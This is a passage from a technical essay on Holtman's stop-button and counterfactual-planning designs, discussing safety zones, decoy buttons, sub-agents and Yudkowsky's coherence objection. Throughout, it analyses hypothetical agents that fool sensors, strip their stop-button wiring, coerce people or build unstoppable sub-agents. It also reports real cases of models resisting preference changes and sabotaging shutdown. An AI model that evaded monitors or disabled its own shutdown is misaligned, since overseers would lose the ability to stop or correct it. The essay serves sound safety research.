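Here breach is 1 while the sensors detect an intruder and 0 otherwise, and β sets the size of the penalty. With β = 200 and B = 500,000, the agent loses 100,000,000 points for each step of detected intrusion. Holtman considers a plan with a 99% chance of avoiding detection. The 1% chance of immediate detection means an average loss of 1,000,000 points, twice the most that tampering can earn, so the agent stays out.

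The penalty can fail if detection is delayed. If the false counts started now and the sensors could detect the intruder only 70 steps later, discounting would reduce the expected penalty to about 495,000, slightly less than the maximum gain. The penalty also fails if L's estimate of the chance of detection is much below 0.5%, since 0.5% of 100,000,000 is 500,000. L therefore has to be accurate about small probabilities, which are hard to learn from experience.

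Designers can't solve this by making the penalty enormous, because the penalty also gives the agent a reason to prevent breaches it didn't cause. Suppose a larger factory makes 2,500 paperclips a step, and there is a 1 in 40,000 chance at each step that a falling branch or a lost visitor will enter a zone. That risk lowers the agent's expected score by 2,500 points a step, as much as its entire output adds. The agent would be willing to stop all production if this were the only way to remove the risk. Holtman warns that an agent with a very high β may build defences around its zones that endanger innocent bystanders.

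A large penalty also makes the agent easier to blackmail. Holtman noted in 2019 that someone who threatens an agent with a heavily penalised event can extract a payment even if the threat isn't very credible. If the penalty is 100,000,000 points, it is worth giving up 100 paperclips to avoid a threat that has a one in a million chance of being real.

A penalty also doesn't make any action impossible. Holtman demonstrated this with a simulated cat that appears in the car factory and offers extra petrol cars if the agent removes its own balancing term. The agent refused a bribe of four cars but accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 points for changing its reward function, it refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. Each petrol car is worth 2 points, so the penalty only raised the bribe needed by 5,000 cars.

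#### A decoy button

The agent might discover an easy way to fool the sensors. Holtman therefore adds a third zone as a decoy, containing only a button that gives the agent a reward H when pressed. H is larger than B, so the agent gains more from pressing the button than from tampering. The penalty for a detected breach of this zone is larger than H but smaller than the penalty for the other zones. In the real world, pressing the button shuts the agent down.

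As an invented example, suppose H is 600,000, the penalty for the decoy zone is 1,000,000, and the agent finds a trick with a 0.1% chance of detection.

| Target | Reward if the agent succeeds | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | up to 500,000 | 100,000 | up to 400,000 |
| Decoy | 600,000 | 1,000 | 599,000 |

The trick is now good enough to make attacking the core worthwhile, but the decoy is worth more, so the agent goes to the decoy first and shuts itself down. It doesn't avoid the button, because its planning world leaves out the shutdown, as with SI's other interlocks. An agent with a power limit below 599,000 would stop even sooner, when it first found the plan.

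Holtman assumes that the agent has limited resources. An agent that could attack both zones at once would do so and collect both rewards. The trick also has to work on the decoy's sensors, and L has to predict that it will. The decoy also creates a new incentive to learn to fool the sensors, which becomes by far the most rewarding thing the agent could do because honest production in the small factory is worth 1,000 points. The agent may take harmful steps, such as stealing equipment or deceiving the guards, before it reaches the button and triggers the shutdown. Conitzer's sandbox design has a similar drawback.

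The planning world can give some warning. Holtman suggests adding up the probabilities that the current plan will cause a detected breach or a press of the decoy button at each step from 50 to 500. If the total passes a threshold, the system alerts people or shuts the agent down. Because the agent would first use any trick that beats the sensors to press the decoy button, the probability of a decoy press can reveal a danger that the sensors would miss. The warning is only as reliable as L, and it can't reveal a trick that the planner hasn't yet found.

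### Editing the planning world

If people can read the agent's world model, they have further options. Holtman imagines a model that begins each plan with a long list of physical objects and their positions, and predicts how they will move using recognisable laws of physics. A program could search the predicted states for objects that shouldn't be inside a safety zone, as a second check on the sensors. It could also edit the list before the agent plans.

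For example, the agent's model of the world could include an imaginary wall around the core. The agent would then expect a break-in to be difficult, and nobody would have to pay for a real wall. This only protects the core against plans that the wall would make too difficult to be worthwhile. An agent dealing with a runaway trolley might let it roll towards the core, expecting the wall to stop it.

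Another edit would give the people in the planning world powerful weapons or allies that the real people lack. In the coercion example, this would lower p, the chance that the agent's threat succeeds, and could bring it below 1/9. But Holtman warns that the edit may make ITC more dangerous, because of the effect in the second car factory simulation. The people in ITC's planning world may attack because their terminal doesn't work. Stronger people could do more damage, so the agent would have more reason to lobby or disarm them in advance, and it would do this to the real people.

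The opposite edit is to remove some of the people's real weapons from the list. The agent then can't plan around them, so people are more likely to win any fight. Holtman thinks this suits ITC better and compares it to the emergency stop button on the terminal, whose effect is already invisible to the planner. The drawback is that the agent overestimates its chances of winning, which can make a fight more likely. Hiding the guards' weapons might raise p from 5% to 50%, and SI would then switch from making paperclips to threatening people.

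All of this requires a model that people can interpret. Holtman acknowledges that a learning system might instead produce planning worlds that are almost a black box, from which designers can extract little except the predicted sensor readings. Designers could still use reward caps, safety zones and decoys with such an agent, because these methods need only those readings.

### Wrong predictions and random actions

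Holtman gives a deliberately far-fetched example of how a learning error could defeat a safety zone. The agent has never seen a robot with pink polka dots enter the core's building, so L has to extrapolate, and it wrongly predicts that such a robot has only a 0.027% chance per step of triggering the penalty. The agent therefore paints one of its robots, drives it into the building and tampers with the core to raise its car count. The tampering corrupts the software, which makes the factory explode and kills several people.

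With the penalty of 100,000,000 points from the paperclip example, a 0.027% chance gives an expected penalty of only 27,000 points a step. The robot could spend 18 steps inside and still gain from tampering that earned the full 500,000. The sensors detect the robot when it enters, and an ordinary learning system would probably correct its estimate at once, but the one in the example doesn't correct it in time.

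This particular mistake is unlikely, because predicting that a radar sensor will detect a robot is much easier than driving a car through traffic. Holtman thinks designers could use simulations to estimate how often a learning system makes errors of this kind. In a second example, which involves no safety zone, the agent changes some equipment to speed up production, L fails to predict a slow runaway process, and the factory explodes 20 minutes later. This error is harder to test for, because a simulation will reveal the danger only if its designers have modelled that process. Estimating the risk is harder still when the agent works directly with people, because they also learn and react to what it does.

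Because planners tend to pick plans that their model overrates, Holtman recommended in 2019 that any powerful agent with an imperfect model penalize plans whose outcome is uncertain. As a side effect, Holtman expects such an agent to press people to become more predictable, since they are a major source of uncertainty. Road designers do this too, with signs and markings, but an agent could take it so far that it threatened people's freedom or dignity. People could then use the input terminal to reduce the penalty, since the agent doesn't press them to be predictable in how they use the terminal.

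Random exploration is a separate risk, since the agent might by chance swing a robot arm into its own interlock. Suppose one action in 100 is random, and one random action in a million would break the interlock. The chance of breaking it is then 1 in 100 million per step, but almost 10% over 10 million steps. Holtman would switch off random actions while the sensors detect a breach. This prevents further random movements near the core, but not the one that carried the robot in. Training in a simulator reduces the need to explore later, though Holtman describes safe exploration in the real world as a largely open problem.

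Holtman concludes that no technique can provably reduce these risks to zero, and recommends several safety mechanisms that are unlikely to fail at the same time. The measures in this design are less independent than they look, because the breach penalty, the decoy and the early warning all depend on L, so an error about polka-dotted robots could weaken all three at once. The alarm that calls human responders and the stop button don't use L, but the stop button only works if people can still reach it.

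## Will the agent keep its button working and prepare to be stopped?

A stop button that people can reach is still useless if the agent has removed its wiring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 corrigibility paper, raised this problem in an exchange with Holtman in late 2021. He said that some earlier attempts to make an agent indifferent to its button in effect made it treat a press as impossible. Such an agent has no use for the button, so it will tend to leave the button out when it redesigns itself.

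### A button with no value

The planning world of the safety interlock agent, SI, includes button presses and leaves out only their effect on the agent. Holtman warned in 2019 that it isn't quite accurate to say such an agent believes nobody will ever press the button. The possibility of a press sometimes affects what it does. For example, SI may guard its power supply because it expects people to press the button and then cut the power when the button fails.

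This difference doesn't protect the wiring, though. In the factory that makes 10 paperclips a step for 10 steps, suppose SI can turn the button's wires into one extra paperclip without losing any time. The planner compares 101 paperclips with 100 and strips the wires. People then can't stop the factory after step 2. The input terminal agent, ITC, makes the same comparison if its terminal contains enough metal for one paperclip, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to both designs.

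Yudkowsky also described a stranger failure, in an agent that treats the probability of a button press as fixed, say at 10%, whatever it does. Suppose this agent wants to build a perpetual motion machine. It can commit to getting the button pressed if such machines turn out to be impossible. Because its calculation fixes the chance of a press at 10%, it also limits the chance that the machines are impossible to about 10%, so perpetual motion now seems almost 90% likely to work. SI doesn't have this problem, because its learned prediction function, L, adjusts the estimated probability of a press to the agent's plans.

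Holtman conceded in the exchange that the agent will be indifferent to what happens to its button, and described this as a known side effect that needs its own remedies. The main remedy is to make the same materials easier to get elsewhere. How well this works depends on how much material the agent can use. Suppose the agent can make one extra paperclip from the metal in the terminal, but extracting the metal reduces its output by half a paperclip. A more accessible scrap heap next to the factory doesn't protect the terminal, because the agent gains most by taking both. The heap does protect it if it supplies all the metal the machines can process. If dismantling the terminal would lose the agent more paperclips than the metal would add, the agent has no reason to take the metal even without the heap.

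Neither condition gives the agent a reason to maintain the button. If the button's battery runs down, SI won't replace it. If the button uses electricity that could make one more paperclip, SI will switch it off, however much scrap is lying around. And if SI builds a better factory, it has no reason to include a button.

One of Holtman's designs from 2019 makes neglect less dangerous. A remote operations centre run by people regularly sends the agent a message giving it permission to continue, digitally signed with a secret key. Software in the compute core checks the messages and, if they stop arriving, acts as if the stop button had been pressed. To disable this button, the agent would have to forge the messages by breaking the encryption or stealing the key.

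If SI stripped the receiver in this design, it would still expect 101 paperclips, but in the real world it would make 11 in the first step and then stop. The owners would lose production but keep control. A dead battery would have the same result. The design still relies on the checking software, which SI has no reason to protect.

The 2019 agent had a reason to protect part of its shutdown mechanism. Its model of the world included its own reward function as something that actions could change. In one simulation, Holtman let the car factory agent change the reward it would get for petrol cars after the button press from its normal value of −2. The agent was indifferent to raising the reward to 0.5, because electric cars would still earn 1 and it would still switch to building them. It would not raise the reward to 1 or more.

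This protection came from the balancing term, which subtracts the most that the agent could earn after the press under the original function. If the rewritten agent kept building petrol cars, it would earn less than that maximum under the original function, and the difference would be a loss. The planning worlds of SI and ITC don't include the software that responds to the button or terminal, so these agents expect no loss if something corrupts that software. In this respect, the simpler design seems worse than the earlier one.

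### Unfinished work

An agent that plans as though it will never be stopped may also be doing something dangerous when people stop it. Suppose SI can use a furnace that raises output from 10 paperclips a step to 11 but catches fire if left unattended. The designers subtract 1,000 points for a fire. In SI's planning world, the agent attends to the furnace at every step, so there is never a fire and using the furnace is worth 110 paperclips. SI therefore lights the furnace, and people press the button after step 2. SI does nothing from then on, so the unattended furnace catches fire and the factory burns down.

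The designers' penalty was correct but had no effect, because the planning world leaves out the one event that would cause the fire. Replacing the null action with a prepared shutdown policy helps if that policy can cool the furnace in time. But SI has no reason to choose a furnace that it can shut down safely. If a safer furnace makes 10.9 paperclips a step, SI expects 109 in total from it and picks the dangerous furnace instead.

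Holtman simulated a milder version in 2019. In the car factory, the equipment for electric cars breaks at step 10 unless the agent gives up one car at step 3 to prevent this. As before, people press the button after step 6. An agent without a balancing term prevented the breakdown because it expected to need the equipment. The agent with the balancing term didn't prevent it, so it built electric cars for three steps after the press and then couldn't build anything.

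The agent also neglected useful preparations. In another run, it could interrupt production at step 3 to improve the electric-car line. Raising the line's output from 10 cars a step to 20 would have made up for the lost production within two steps of the button press, but the agent declined. It made the improvement only when the line would build 25 or more cars a step, because it was still comparing electric cars with petrol cars under the old rewards.

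Holtman's remedy is another penalty. In every state, the agent calculates how many points it could score from there if it were pursuing the goal that applies after the button press. If the total is below 5, it loses 10,000 points. With this term, the agent gave up the car at step 3 and kept the electric-car equipment working. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it creates no incentive to lobby. Holtman added a sixth item to the 2015 list of desiderata, which is that the agent should maintain whatever shutdown requires.

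The same idea would work for the furnace. Designers could penalise any state from which the shutdown policy can't reach a safe condition, and SI would then choose the model worth 109. This requires L to predict what the shutdown policy would do, although the agent may never have used it. Designers also have to define what counts as safe.

Holtman generalised the penalty in 2020 for agents with an input terminal. An agent that makes only petrol cars may dismantle everything it doesn't need for them, making a new goal entered at the terminal hard to carry out. The reward function can therefore penalise the agent for losing the ability to pursue a range of other goals, such as making paperclips, though this protects only the abilities that somebody has thought to include.

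Contracts and records are harder to cover. Suppose a supplier offers ITC a discount worth 1 point a step for 25 steps, with a cancellation fee of 100 points. ITC expects to gain 25 points, because in its planning world its goal never changes and it never cancels. If people enter a new goal after step 6 and the contract is canceled, they have saved 6 points and owe 100. Neither agent has a reason to write instructions for whoever runs the factory next, since each expects to keep running it.

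A commenter in the 2021 discussion imagined a far worse case, in which the agent's plan begins by releasing a dozen biological, technological or political hazards. These could get out of control when a safeguard removes one of the systems coordinating them. Holtman replied that counterfactual planning isn't meant to clean up a mess already under way when people press the button too late. Holtman also didn't think cleaning up was among the problems Yudkowsky had been stressing.

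It's fair to separate the two problems, because any stop button can be pressed too late. But the design can worsen the harm left after a stop, because SI values a hazard as though SI will always be there to contain it, just as it values the furnace. A planner that expected to be stopped might choose hazards that fade without supervision, though it would also have a reason to disable the button.

ITC has an advantage here because it keeps planning after people change its goal. Holtman came to think that designing a safe full shutdown in advance is harder than giving the agent specific instructions at the time. People could use the terminal to tell ITC to cool the furnace, cancel the contract and hand over the passwords. This works if the danger leaves them enough time to write the instructions and the agent still has the equipment to carry them out.

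### Sub-agents without a stop button

Protecting the compute core prevents an agent from making itself more intelligent by altering its own software, but Holtman points out that the agent can still build a more capable sub-agent outside the core. Such a sub-agent may be the hardest thing to clean up when the agent is stopped.

Interlocks don't produce paperclips, so SI has no reason to give them to a sub-agent, and it may even have a reason to leave them out. SI's planning world is deliberately inaccurate only about SI's own operating mode. A sub-agent is part of the environment, so L correctly predicts that a stop button on the sub-agent would work. Suppose SI can spend step 1 building a sub-agent that makes 5 paperclips a step from step 2 onwards, and people will press every stop button in the factory after step 2.

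| Plan | SI's planning world | Real world |
|---|---|---|
| No sub-agent | 100 | 20 |
| Sub-agent with a stop button | 95 | 15 |
| Sub-agent without a stop button | 135 | 55 |

SI builds the sub-agent without a button. In the real world, the sub-agent makes 40 of its paperclips after people have tried to stop everything.

A power limit U_max of 150 doesn't prevent this, because the plan is worth only 135. If the sub-agent could make 10 paperclips a step, the plan would be worth 180 and the interlock would stop SI before it started building. But the limit takes effect too late if the sub-agent turns out to be more productive than L predicted. Suppose nobody presses anything, and at step 4 the sub-agent finds a way to make 40 paperclips a step. SI's expected total for the remaining seven steps rises to 350, so the interlock stops SI, but the sub-agent keeps running.

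In 2019, Holtman simulated a car factory agent that could build a second petrol-car line run by a sub-agent. One type of sub-agent stopped on a signal from the main agent and the other couldn't be stopped, but both cost the same. Four versions of the main agent behaved as follows:

| Main agent | Sub-agent it built | Did it lobby? |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing term | stoppable | yes |
| Balancing term | either, with no preference | no |
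| Balancing term and penalty for losing the ability to shut down well | stoppable | no |
| 90% of the balancing term | stoppable | a little |

Reducing the balancing term to 90% makes the agent give some weight to what happens after the press. It then avoids an unstoppable sub-agent, but it also lobbies for delay.

The penalty gives the best result in this table, but if the sub-agent builds only petrol engines, the main agent still has no reason to make it stoppable, because the reward function after the press counts complete cars. Even the stoppable sub-agents caused some waste. The stop signal took one step to arrive, and the agents with a full balancing term sent it only after the press, so the second line built ten more unwanted cars.

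Holtman expected advanced agents to prefer sub-agents they can control, because they can't be sure which tasks they will need done later. The 2019 argument that the design meets the desideratum about sub-agents relies on this expectation, so it is less certain than the mathematical proofs. Even if the main agent can control its sub-agents, people may not be able to stop them through it. SI does nothing in stop mode, so it never tells its sub-agents to stop. ITC could tell them to stop if people entered a goal that required it. The permission messages might work better for SI, provided every sub-agent needed its own messages from people to keep running.

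Society could help by making sure that the cheapest components on the market come with stop functions. In the example above, a small price difference wouldn't be enough, because SI gains 35 paperclips by building a sub-agent without a stop button and loses 5 by building one with it. Components without stop functions would have to be very expensive or unavailable.

Designers could also penalise the main agent for creating anything that people can't stop, but they would have to define "creating" and "stop". Holtman imagines that the agent starts and subsidises a hobby club where people build petrol engines. When people press the button, the agent should probably end the subsidy, but it's unclear whether it should also disband the club or prevent the members from starting another with their own money. Holtman suggests using property rights to draw the boundary, so that "stop" applies to what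 the agent owns. An agent could get around such a rule by giving its sub-agents away.

In 2021, Holtman still considered the general problem of stopping every possible sub-agent in an emergency unsolved. One obstacle is that a model with many agents acting in the same world quickly becomes too complicated for proofs. Another, which Holtman noted in 2020, is that building an unstoppable sub-agent can be a winning move in some competitive situations. A rival gains nothing by threatening the main agent if the sub-agent will keep going anyway.

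### Rewarding a working switch

Designers could make the agent value its off switch instead of relying on indifference. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi proposes an agent whose score has five parts. From most to least heavily weighted, they reward waiting for human approval, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure in the safety parts.

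The part about the switch is

U_2 = −|P(switch works if the agent does nothing) − P(switch works after the action)|

Suppose the switch would work with probability 0.99 if the agent did nothing. Stripping the wires reduces this to 0, so the agent scores −0.99 on this part, which one extra paperclip can't offset. Small risks are harder to exclude because an action that reduces the probability by 0.01 scores only −0.01. To rule out such an action, the weight on this part has to be more than 100 times the largest possible gain from the task.

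The vertical bars in the formula mean that the agent is penalised for improving the switch as well as for damaging it. If the switch is rusting and will work with probability 0.2 unless someone intervenes, a full repair scores −0.8. Nayebi intends the term to preserve access to the switch rather than maximise it, so that the agent won't keep adding ways to be switched off. But the term also gives the agent a reason not to repair its switch. The agent has no reason to report the fault either, because the part about truth requires only that everything it says is true, and it can meet that requirement by saying nothing.

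A simpler term would subtract points whenever the switch doesn't work, whatever the cause. This has a different weakness:

| Situation | Penalty whenever the switch doesn't work | Penalty for changing whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could strip the switch for parts | reason not to | reason not to |
| The switch is rusting and the agent could repair it | reason to repair it | reason not to repair it |
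| People disconnect the switch to move it | reason to stop them | reason not to interfere |

Either kind of penalty would resolve Yudkowsky's objection in the simple case. If SI loses 50 points for every step its button is broken, stripping the wires is worth 101 − 500 = −399, so it leaves them alone. The penalty depends on the physical button, not the operating mode, so SI is still indifferent to the mode and has no direct incentive to prevent a press. Designers have to define "working" by the wiring, for example by whether a signal from the button reaches the core. If they defined it as "a press stops the agent", the button would never count as working in SI's planning world.

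The penalty can still give SI an indirect reason to keep people away from the button. Suppose each press has a 1% chance of breaking it. SI predicts a press after step 2, which could leave the button broken for eight steps, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 8 × 50 = 4 points. SI would therefore give up three paperclips to lock the door to the button room. Designers could end the penalty after the first press, but if maintaining the button takes one paperclip a step, SI would then gain by getting someone to press it early. Both incentives remain, but they are small if the button is sturdy and needs almost no maintenance.

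With ITC, the designers can safely measure whether the terminal works by putting a sensor on the terminal itself, because the terminal belongs to the rest of the world and the later signals still don't affect any reward. If they instead checked whether the core had received the function that people typed in, they would create a path from the later signals to the reward, and the agent could improve its score by making sure that people never typed anything.

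Sub-agents would need their own term. Nayebi's proof covers them by defining the action that starts a new agent so that the new agent inherits all five parts of the score. This is reasonable for software that can only start copies of itself through a fixed command, but a factory that can assemble computers has other ways to build an agent. People also can't rely on inspecting whatever it builds, because Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the safety rules. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, however.

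People can replace the reward function, including any term in it that protects the terminal. If they leave that term out of an update, ITC is free to scrap the terminal before they can enter another update.

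## Could a capable, learning system keep planning with the false model?

Holtman's agents are safe only while they keep planning with the error their designers put in the world model. In the late 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky doubted that a highly capable agent would keep doing so.

### A false belief under pressure

Yudkowsky's argument is about *coherence*, which here means roughly that an agent's choices fit together as the pursuit of one goal, so that nobody can lead it through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. A coherent agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, so a working stop button needs some exception to coherence. Yudkowsky expects such exceptions to disappear as an agent becomes more intelligent. Developers could build a weak AI that thinks 2 + 2 = 5, but he strongly suspects that it would start to act as if 2 + 2 = 4 if they made it much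 more intelligent.

This problem is worse because developers have to train the system while it is too weak to harm them, then rely on it for tasks where a bad output could kill them before they can mark it as bad. If the exception stops holding between training and use, no test will reveal this in time.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a later version of the argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. Solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and a safeguard is another obstacle, so the kind of thinking that makes an AI useful is also the kind that gets past its programmers' constraints. The MIRI text compares safety tests to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. He may behave well in the town only because the townspeople can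 still remove him.

Holtman agrees that a stop button conflicts with the usual idea of a coherent agent. When Yudkowsky asked which coherence constraint the design violates, Holtman named the requirement that the agent's world model accurately describe the inside of its own compute core. The rest of the model can be as accurate as learning allows. Holtman considers this inaccuracy far milder than false arithmetic, and adds that people are good at predicting the actions of someone who plans sensibly but holds one false belief, such as that global warming is a hoax.

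I expect an AI that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would keep running into trouble, because it would count four bolts whenever it put two pairs in a box. The learning system of SI, the safety interlock agent, gets no such evidence against its false planning world. SI's production forecasts turn out too high when people press the button, but L, the only part of SI that learns, predicts just the environment. Fixed software places L in the same false planning world at every step, however much L improves.

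The arithmetic comparison works better for a system that developers train as a whole. If they reward a single network until it behaves as though its button doesn't matter, they have no separate piece of software to hold fixed. The "false model" then only describes how the network behaved in training, and further training or a new situation could change that behaviour. Holtman accepts that a future kind of machine learning might outperform all others and be incompatible with every known stop-button technique, but considers this fairly unlikely.

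Commenters on the MIRI text disagree about what current language models show. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences. One commenter answers that later research found similarly capable models that didn't resist, so intelligence alone doesn't explain the behaviour. The same commenter discusses a test in which Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky AI behaviour, found models sabotaging a shutdown mechanism. The researcher Neel Nanda concluded that the models were confused about what they were supposed to do. A Palisade employee replied that confusion isn't the full explanation, because models sometimes resisted even when told explicitly which order had priority.

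These cases are relevant to whether capable AI systems resist shutdown by default. They can't show whether a system would keep planning with a deliberately false world model, because none of these systems had one.

### A reward that makes any agent rational

Holtman also argues that the agent need not count as incoherent, using the reward function R^π described earlier, which gives the agent a point whenever it follows its own policy. SI never loses a point under this function, though it can lose paperclips. In the factory that makes 10 paperclips a step for 10 steps, suppose a supplier knows that people will press the button after step 2. The supplier offers SI a machine for 5 paperclips in step 1 that adds one paperclip a step from step 3 onwards. SI expects 100 − 5 + 8 = 103 paperclips, so it buys the machine. Then people press the button, and the factory has made a net 15 paperclips instead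 of 20, but SI scores 10 out of 10 under R^π with or without the trade. The supplier could do this to every such factory.

Holtman uses R^π to argue that an agent can be called incoherent only relative to a specified reward function. For example, a poker program trained to lose looks easy to exploit if we judge it by its winnings, but it is doing what its designers rewarded.

Another participant in the 2021 exchange sketched a proof that a reasonable kind of corrigibility violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, four standard conditions under which someone's preferences can be described as maximising expected utility. Holtman's first impression was that the proof worked if rewards could depend only on the final state, but failed if they could depend on the whole history and the actions taken. R^π depends on the actions, so a proof limited to final-state rewards doesn't apply to it.

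None of this answers Yudkowsky's prediction, because some R^π also fits an agent that destroys its button.

Some commenters on the MIRI text doubt that the axioms describe intelligent agents. People, companies, animals and language models routinely violate them, perhaps because following them takes too much computation. A defender replied that they are still the best theorems available, and that nobody discards Newton's predictions about gravity because his theory has flaws. The examples show that an agent can be fairly intelligent without being fully coherent, but Yudkowsky is concerned with agents far more capable than these.

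### Finding the off switch in a learned model

A reader of Holtman's 2021 posts raised a more practical difficulty. A capable agent's world model will probably be a huge network of concepts that the agent learns and keeps revising. Even if designers could identify and delete a node that meant "I get turned off", the system might reinvent the idea, or it might represent the idea in four unconnected ways, all of which the designers would have to find.

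Holtman replied that they don't need to look for it, because the falsehood is in the hand-written structure around L. L determines only what happens inside the state nodes. It can be a neural network that nobody understands, and it can represent the button, the wires and the people in any form, but the hand-written arrows still let the planned policy choose every action, before and after a press.

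Another reader asked what happens when the agent learns about itself. The reader argued that it would then have a reason to remove the button or build a copy of itself with a correct model, and that an agent unable to learn about itself would hardly seem generally intelligent.

Holtman grants that the agent has the data it needs to learn about itself. Each entry in its record shows what it did in some state, so a second learning system could use the record to produce a prediction M of the agent's own policy π, with M ≈ π. But the designers decide whether the planner uses M, and in Holtman's agents it doesn't. Holtman sees no law of nature that requires a useful AGI to have every human mental ability.

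The MIRI text describes an AI that reads its own documentation, discovers its button and tries to keep people from pressing it. SI can read its documentation too, but knowing about the button doesn't change its plans. The reader's worry about a copy is harder to dismiss, because SI may well build sub-agents that people can't stop, including copies of itself.

The agent can also gain knowledge of the core in L itself, either by observing the core directly or by reading the design documents online. The hand-built structure doesn't prevent this.

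### A model that ignores the proposed action

The planner needs L(s′, s, a) to predict what would follow from any action a that it might consider. Suppose the learning system produces this function instead:

L⁻(s′, s, a) = S(s′, s, π(s))

L⁻ computes what the agent's own core would do in state s and predicts the result, so the proposed action a does not affect the prediction.

The heater agent shows why this could go unnoticed. Suppose it has always heated the room when it was cold.

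| Action in a cold room | True chance that it becomes warm | Chance under L⁻ | In the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.8 | 0.8 | yes |
| Wait | 0 | 0.8 | no |

L⁻ fits the record because the recorded action was always π(s). A reader asked Holtman why L⁻ wouldn't then count as a good model. Holtman answered that reasonable learning also covers actions missing from the record. A test can show the error in L⁻ by pairing a state with an action that the agent would never choose there. In this case, people leave the heater off in a cold room. L⁻ gives an 80% chance that the room will become warm, but the room stays cold.

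The mistake affects the agent as soon as it plans. With 10 points for a warm room and a cost of 2 for heating, heating is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 under L⁻, and waiting is worth 8. The agent therefore waits in the cold, expecting the warmth that heating would have produced. Holtman connects this to the *five-and-ten problem*, a puzzle about an agent that reasons about its own choice and reaches absurd conclusions about the option it won't take.

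Random exploration adds the missing cases to the record. If the agent acts at random in one step out of ten, choosing equally between heating and waiting, it will wait in about five of every hundred steps when the room is cold. L⁻ predicts that the room will become warm after about four of those five waits. If L⁻ were right, the chance of the room staying cold all five times would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

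A preference for simple models often helps too. To predict what a sophisticated agent will do, L⁻ has to describe the agent's planner, which an ordinary model of the environment doesn't need to do. But the preference can also favour L⁻ when the agent is simple. For the heater, "cold rooms usually become warm" is a shorter rule than one that mentions the heater. Holtman claims only that simplicity usually leads to a correct L if the record is large enough, especially if it includes random exploration. When the agent's behaviour is simple and predictable, learning a correct L depends mostly on that exploration.

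Holtman mentions that a model of the core inside L could give SI an incentive to guard its stop button, but considers this very unlikely with a high-quality learning system. Suppose L is correct while the button is up, but predicts that the machines will ignore all commands once it is down. As with the imaginary explosives, SI then expects a press to end production, so it disables the button.

SI can't correct this error from its own record. Whenever the button is down, the core sends the null action, so the agent never sees how the machines would respond to a command. Trying random actions while the agent is running doesn't help, and doing so after a press would defeat the purpose of the button. A preference for simpler models favours the correct L, because the wrong one needs an extra rule about the button. But an agent that has read about other factories, where stop buttons cut the power,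 has some reason to add that rule.

Designers would have to collect the missing evidence themselves. Holtman describes separate test equipment that sets up a state and an action and observes the result. Here, people could press the button, disconnect the core and send commands to the machines by hand. If the machines run when L predicted they wouldn't, the designers have found the error before it can do harm.

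### Recognising a press and staying within tested conditions

Alex Turner, who studies why AI agents might seek power, raised related doubts about Holtman's 2019 paper. Turner thought its result might apply only when designers can already pick out the event "button pressed" in the agent's world model. If the agent receives just a 0 or a 1 from the button, how can it distinguish worlds where people press the button from worlds where a rock falls on it?

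In Holtman's design, any press stops the agent, whether a person or a rock caused it. A system trained to tell the two apart might fail in an emergency, and Holtman would rather accept an occasional accidental stop. For SI, the interlock reads the real button's signal, so the button works without anyone having to find the press inside L.

Turner's doubt about testing is harder to answer. Holtman had suggested that a black-box model could be made reliable by testing it under the conditions it will face, then keeping its environment within those conditions. Turner replied that people might not survive the tests, and asked whether they would have to pause the world forever.

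Holtman answered with the example of a paperclip factory whose designers try to keep the agent inside and keep intruders and radically new technologies out. They combine physical barriers, human overseers, automatic interlocks and features of the agent's design, such as penalties and counterfactual planning.

This is a sensible plan for a factory, but people would want an AGI to do many jobs that change the conditions it works in. An agent that invents new materials or negotiates with strangers will soon meet situations that nobody has tested. Turner also suggested that the first AGI could be far messier than the mathematical agents in these papers. Unless there are massive breakthroughs, Holtman advises against building a system that rebuilds its whole way of reasoning.

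### Ways to build it

Holtman's 2021 paper contains no simulations of its own. It refers readers to the 2020 car factory simulations, which don't test whether a learned L would be good enough, because the agent in them had nothing to learn.

The most direct way to build a counterfactual planner is to change the planning step of an existing model-based learner. Some recent systems already have the necessary parts. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controller with two separately trained models. One, a world model, learns how actions change the scene, without any task information. The other learns from demonstrations which situation should come next in a task. A search procedure then tests action sequences in the world model and picks one that should lead to that situation.

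The world model corresponds to L, and an engineer could add an operating mode outside the model without retraining it. In tests with block pushing, a robot arm and a simulated four-legged robot, the controller kept the two kinds of knowledge apart and still performed about as well as a policy trained on the same demonstrations with the actions included.

These are narrow tasks, though, and the system also illustrates the problem of untested actions. World models of this type can be unreliable outside their training data, so Masip and colleagues start the search from actions similar to those in the data. That is reasonable for controlling a robot, but a safety argument for SI depends on accurate predictions about what happens when the button is down, and the data may not include such cases.

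A simpler option is to train the agent in a simulator where pressing the button has no effect on it, then use the learned model in the real world without further learning, so that nothing can correct the false part. Holtman says developers build many current systems this way, which is why those systems don't resist being switched off. He still finds the method unsatisfactory in theory, because it may rule out some useful kinds of advanced AI. A frozen model can't adapt when the factory changes, and it keeps any unintended mistakes from the simulator.

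R^π could also serve as the reward for training a model-free agent, the direct but perhaps impractically slow method mentioned earlier. To assign rewards, the trainers would need to know what π would do in each situation, which usually means they already have a counterfactual planner. The trained agent would imitate that planner and would be reliable only in situations similar to those in training. Of these methods, this one seems the most vulnerable to Yudkowsky's objection.

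### Learning rules that disregard interruptions

Holtman thinks it is more practical to adapt a model-free method for a particular design, and calls this "very straightforward" for SI. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Holtman cited two papers as evidence that removing certain events from the training record can work, but neither paper relies on removing anything. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) warn that deleting interrupted episodes is likely to bias what the agent learns. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy and ask which learning rules will ignore it.

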